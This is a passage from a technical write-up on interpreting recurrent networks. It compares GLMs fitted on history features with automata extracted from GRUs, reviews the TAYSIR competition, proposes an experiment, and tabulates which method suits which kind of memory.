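No published study seems to have both fitted a history-feature model to a network and extracted an automaton from it. Godara and colleagues came close. They fitted GLMs to their GRUs and clustered the same networks' outputs, but did not record transitions between the clusters. Weiss and colleagues compared two kinds of automaton. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) combines regression with extraction, but it regresses on the hidden vectors rather than on named features of the history, and uses the regression to find where the network and the automaton disagree.

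A 2023 competition could have compared history-feature models with automata, but when the organisers wrote up the results, they did not yet know what methods the teams had used. In *TAYSIR Competition*, Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) describe how they released trained networks and accepted any simpler model that copied them. More than 40 teams registered and seven submitted models. On six of the eleven classification tasks, the best copies made almost no errors.

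They scored simplicity by memory use and running time, which are poor measures of readability. Even an empty model used 120 megabytes on their machine. Their own clustering method did no better than chance on several tasks, but they had left out the networks it copied perfectly, so those results understate how well it works in general.

The competition's networks are public, and the bit-game GRU would be another good subject. The experiment would also need control networks whose memory is known, such as GRUs trained to copy the one-score policy, parity and the ideal HMM predictor. It could run as follows:

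1. Generate one set of histories for all the methods, with random guesses as inputs, and hold out whole sequences.
2. Fit GLMs with nested sets of features.
3. Extract probabilistic automata at several tolerances, and weighted automata with one to ten dimensions.
4. Compare their average KL divergence from the network on the held-out sequences, on much longer sequences, and in a closed loop.
5. Average the GLM's errors separately for each state of the automaton.

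The last step would connect the two methods. If a GLM's predictions are consistently too high in one state and too low in another, the network distinguishes the two states in a way the features don't capture. In task 3 of the bit game, these states might correspond to whose turn it is.

Measuring simplicity by counting fitted parameters would favor GLMs, because the count leaves out the researcher's knowledge built into their features. A fairer test would fix the feature list before anyone looked at the network.

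### Which method suits which memory

| Memory | Best first choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The last few symbols | Either | A few lagged terms, or $2^n$ states for bits |
| A fading average | History-feature model | One number replaces many states |
| A count over a long fixed window | History-feature model | An automaton has to store the whole window |
| A run length | History-feature model, or an automaton if the run is capped | An uncapped counter needs infinitely many states |
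| Parity or position in a cycle | Finite automaton | A few states, which n-gram scores can miss entirely |
| A belief about a hidden state | Weighted automaton with rescaling | As many numbers as there are hidden states |
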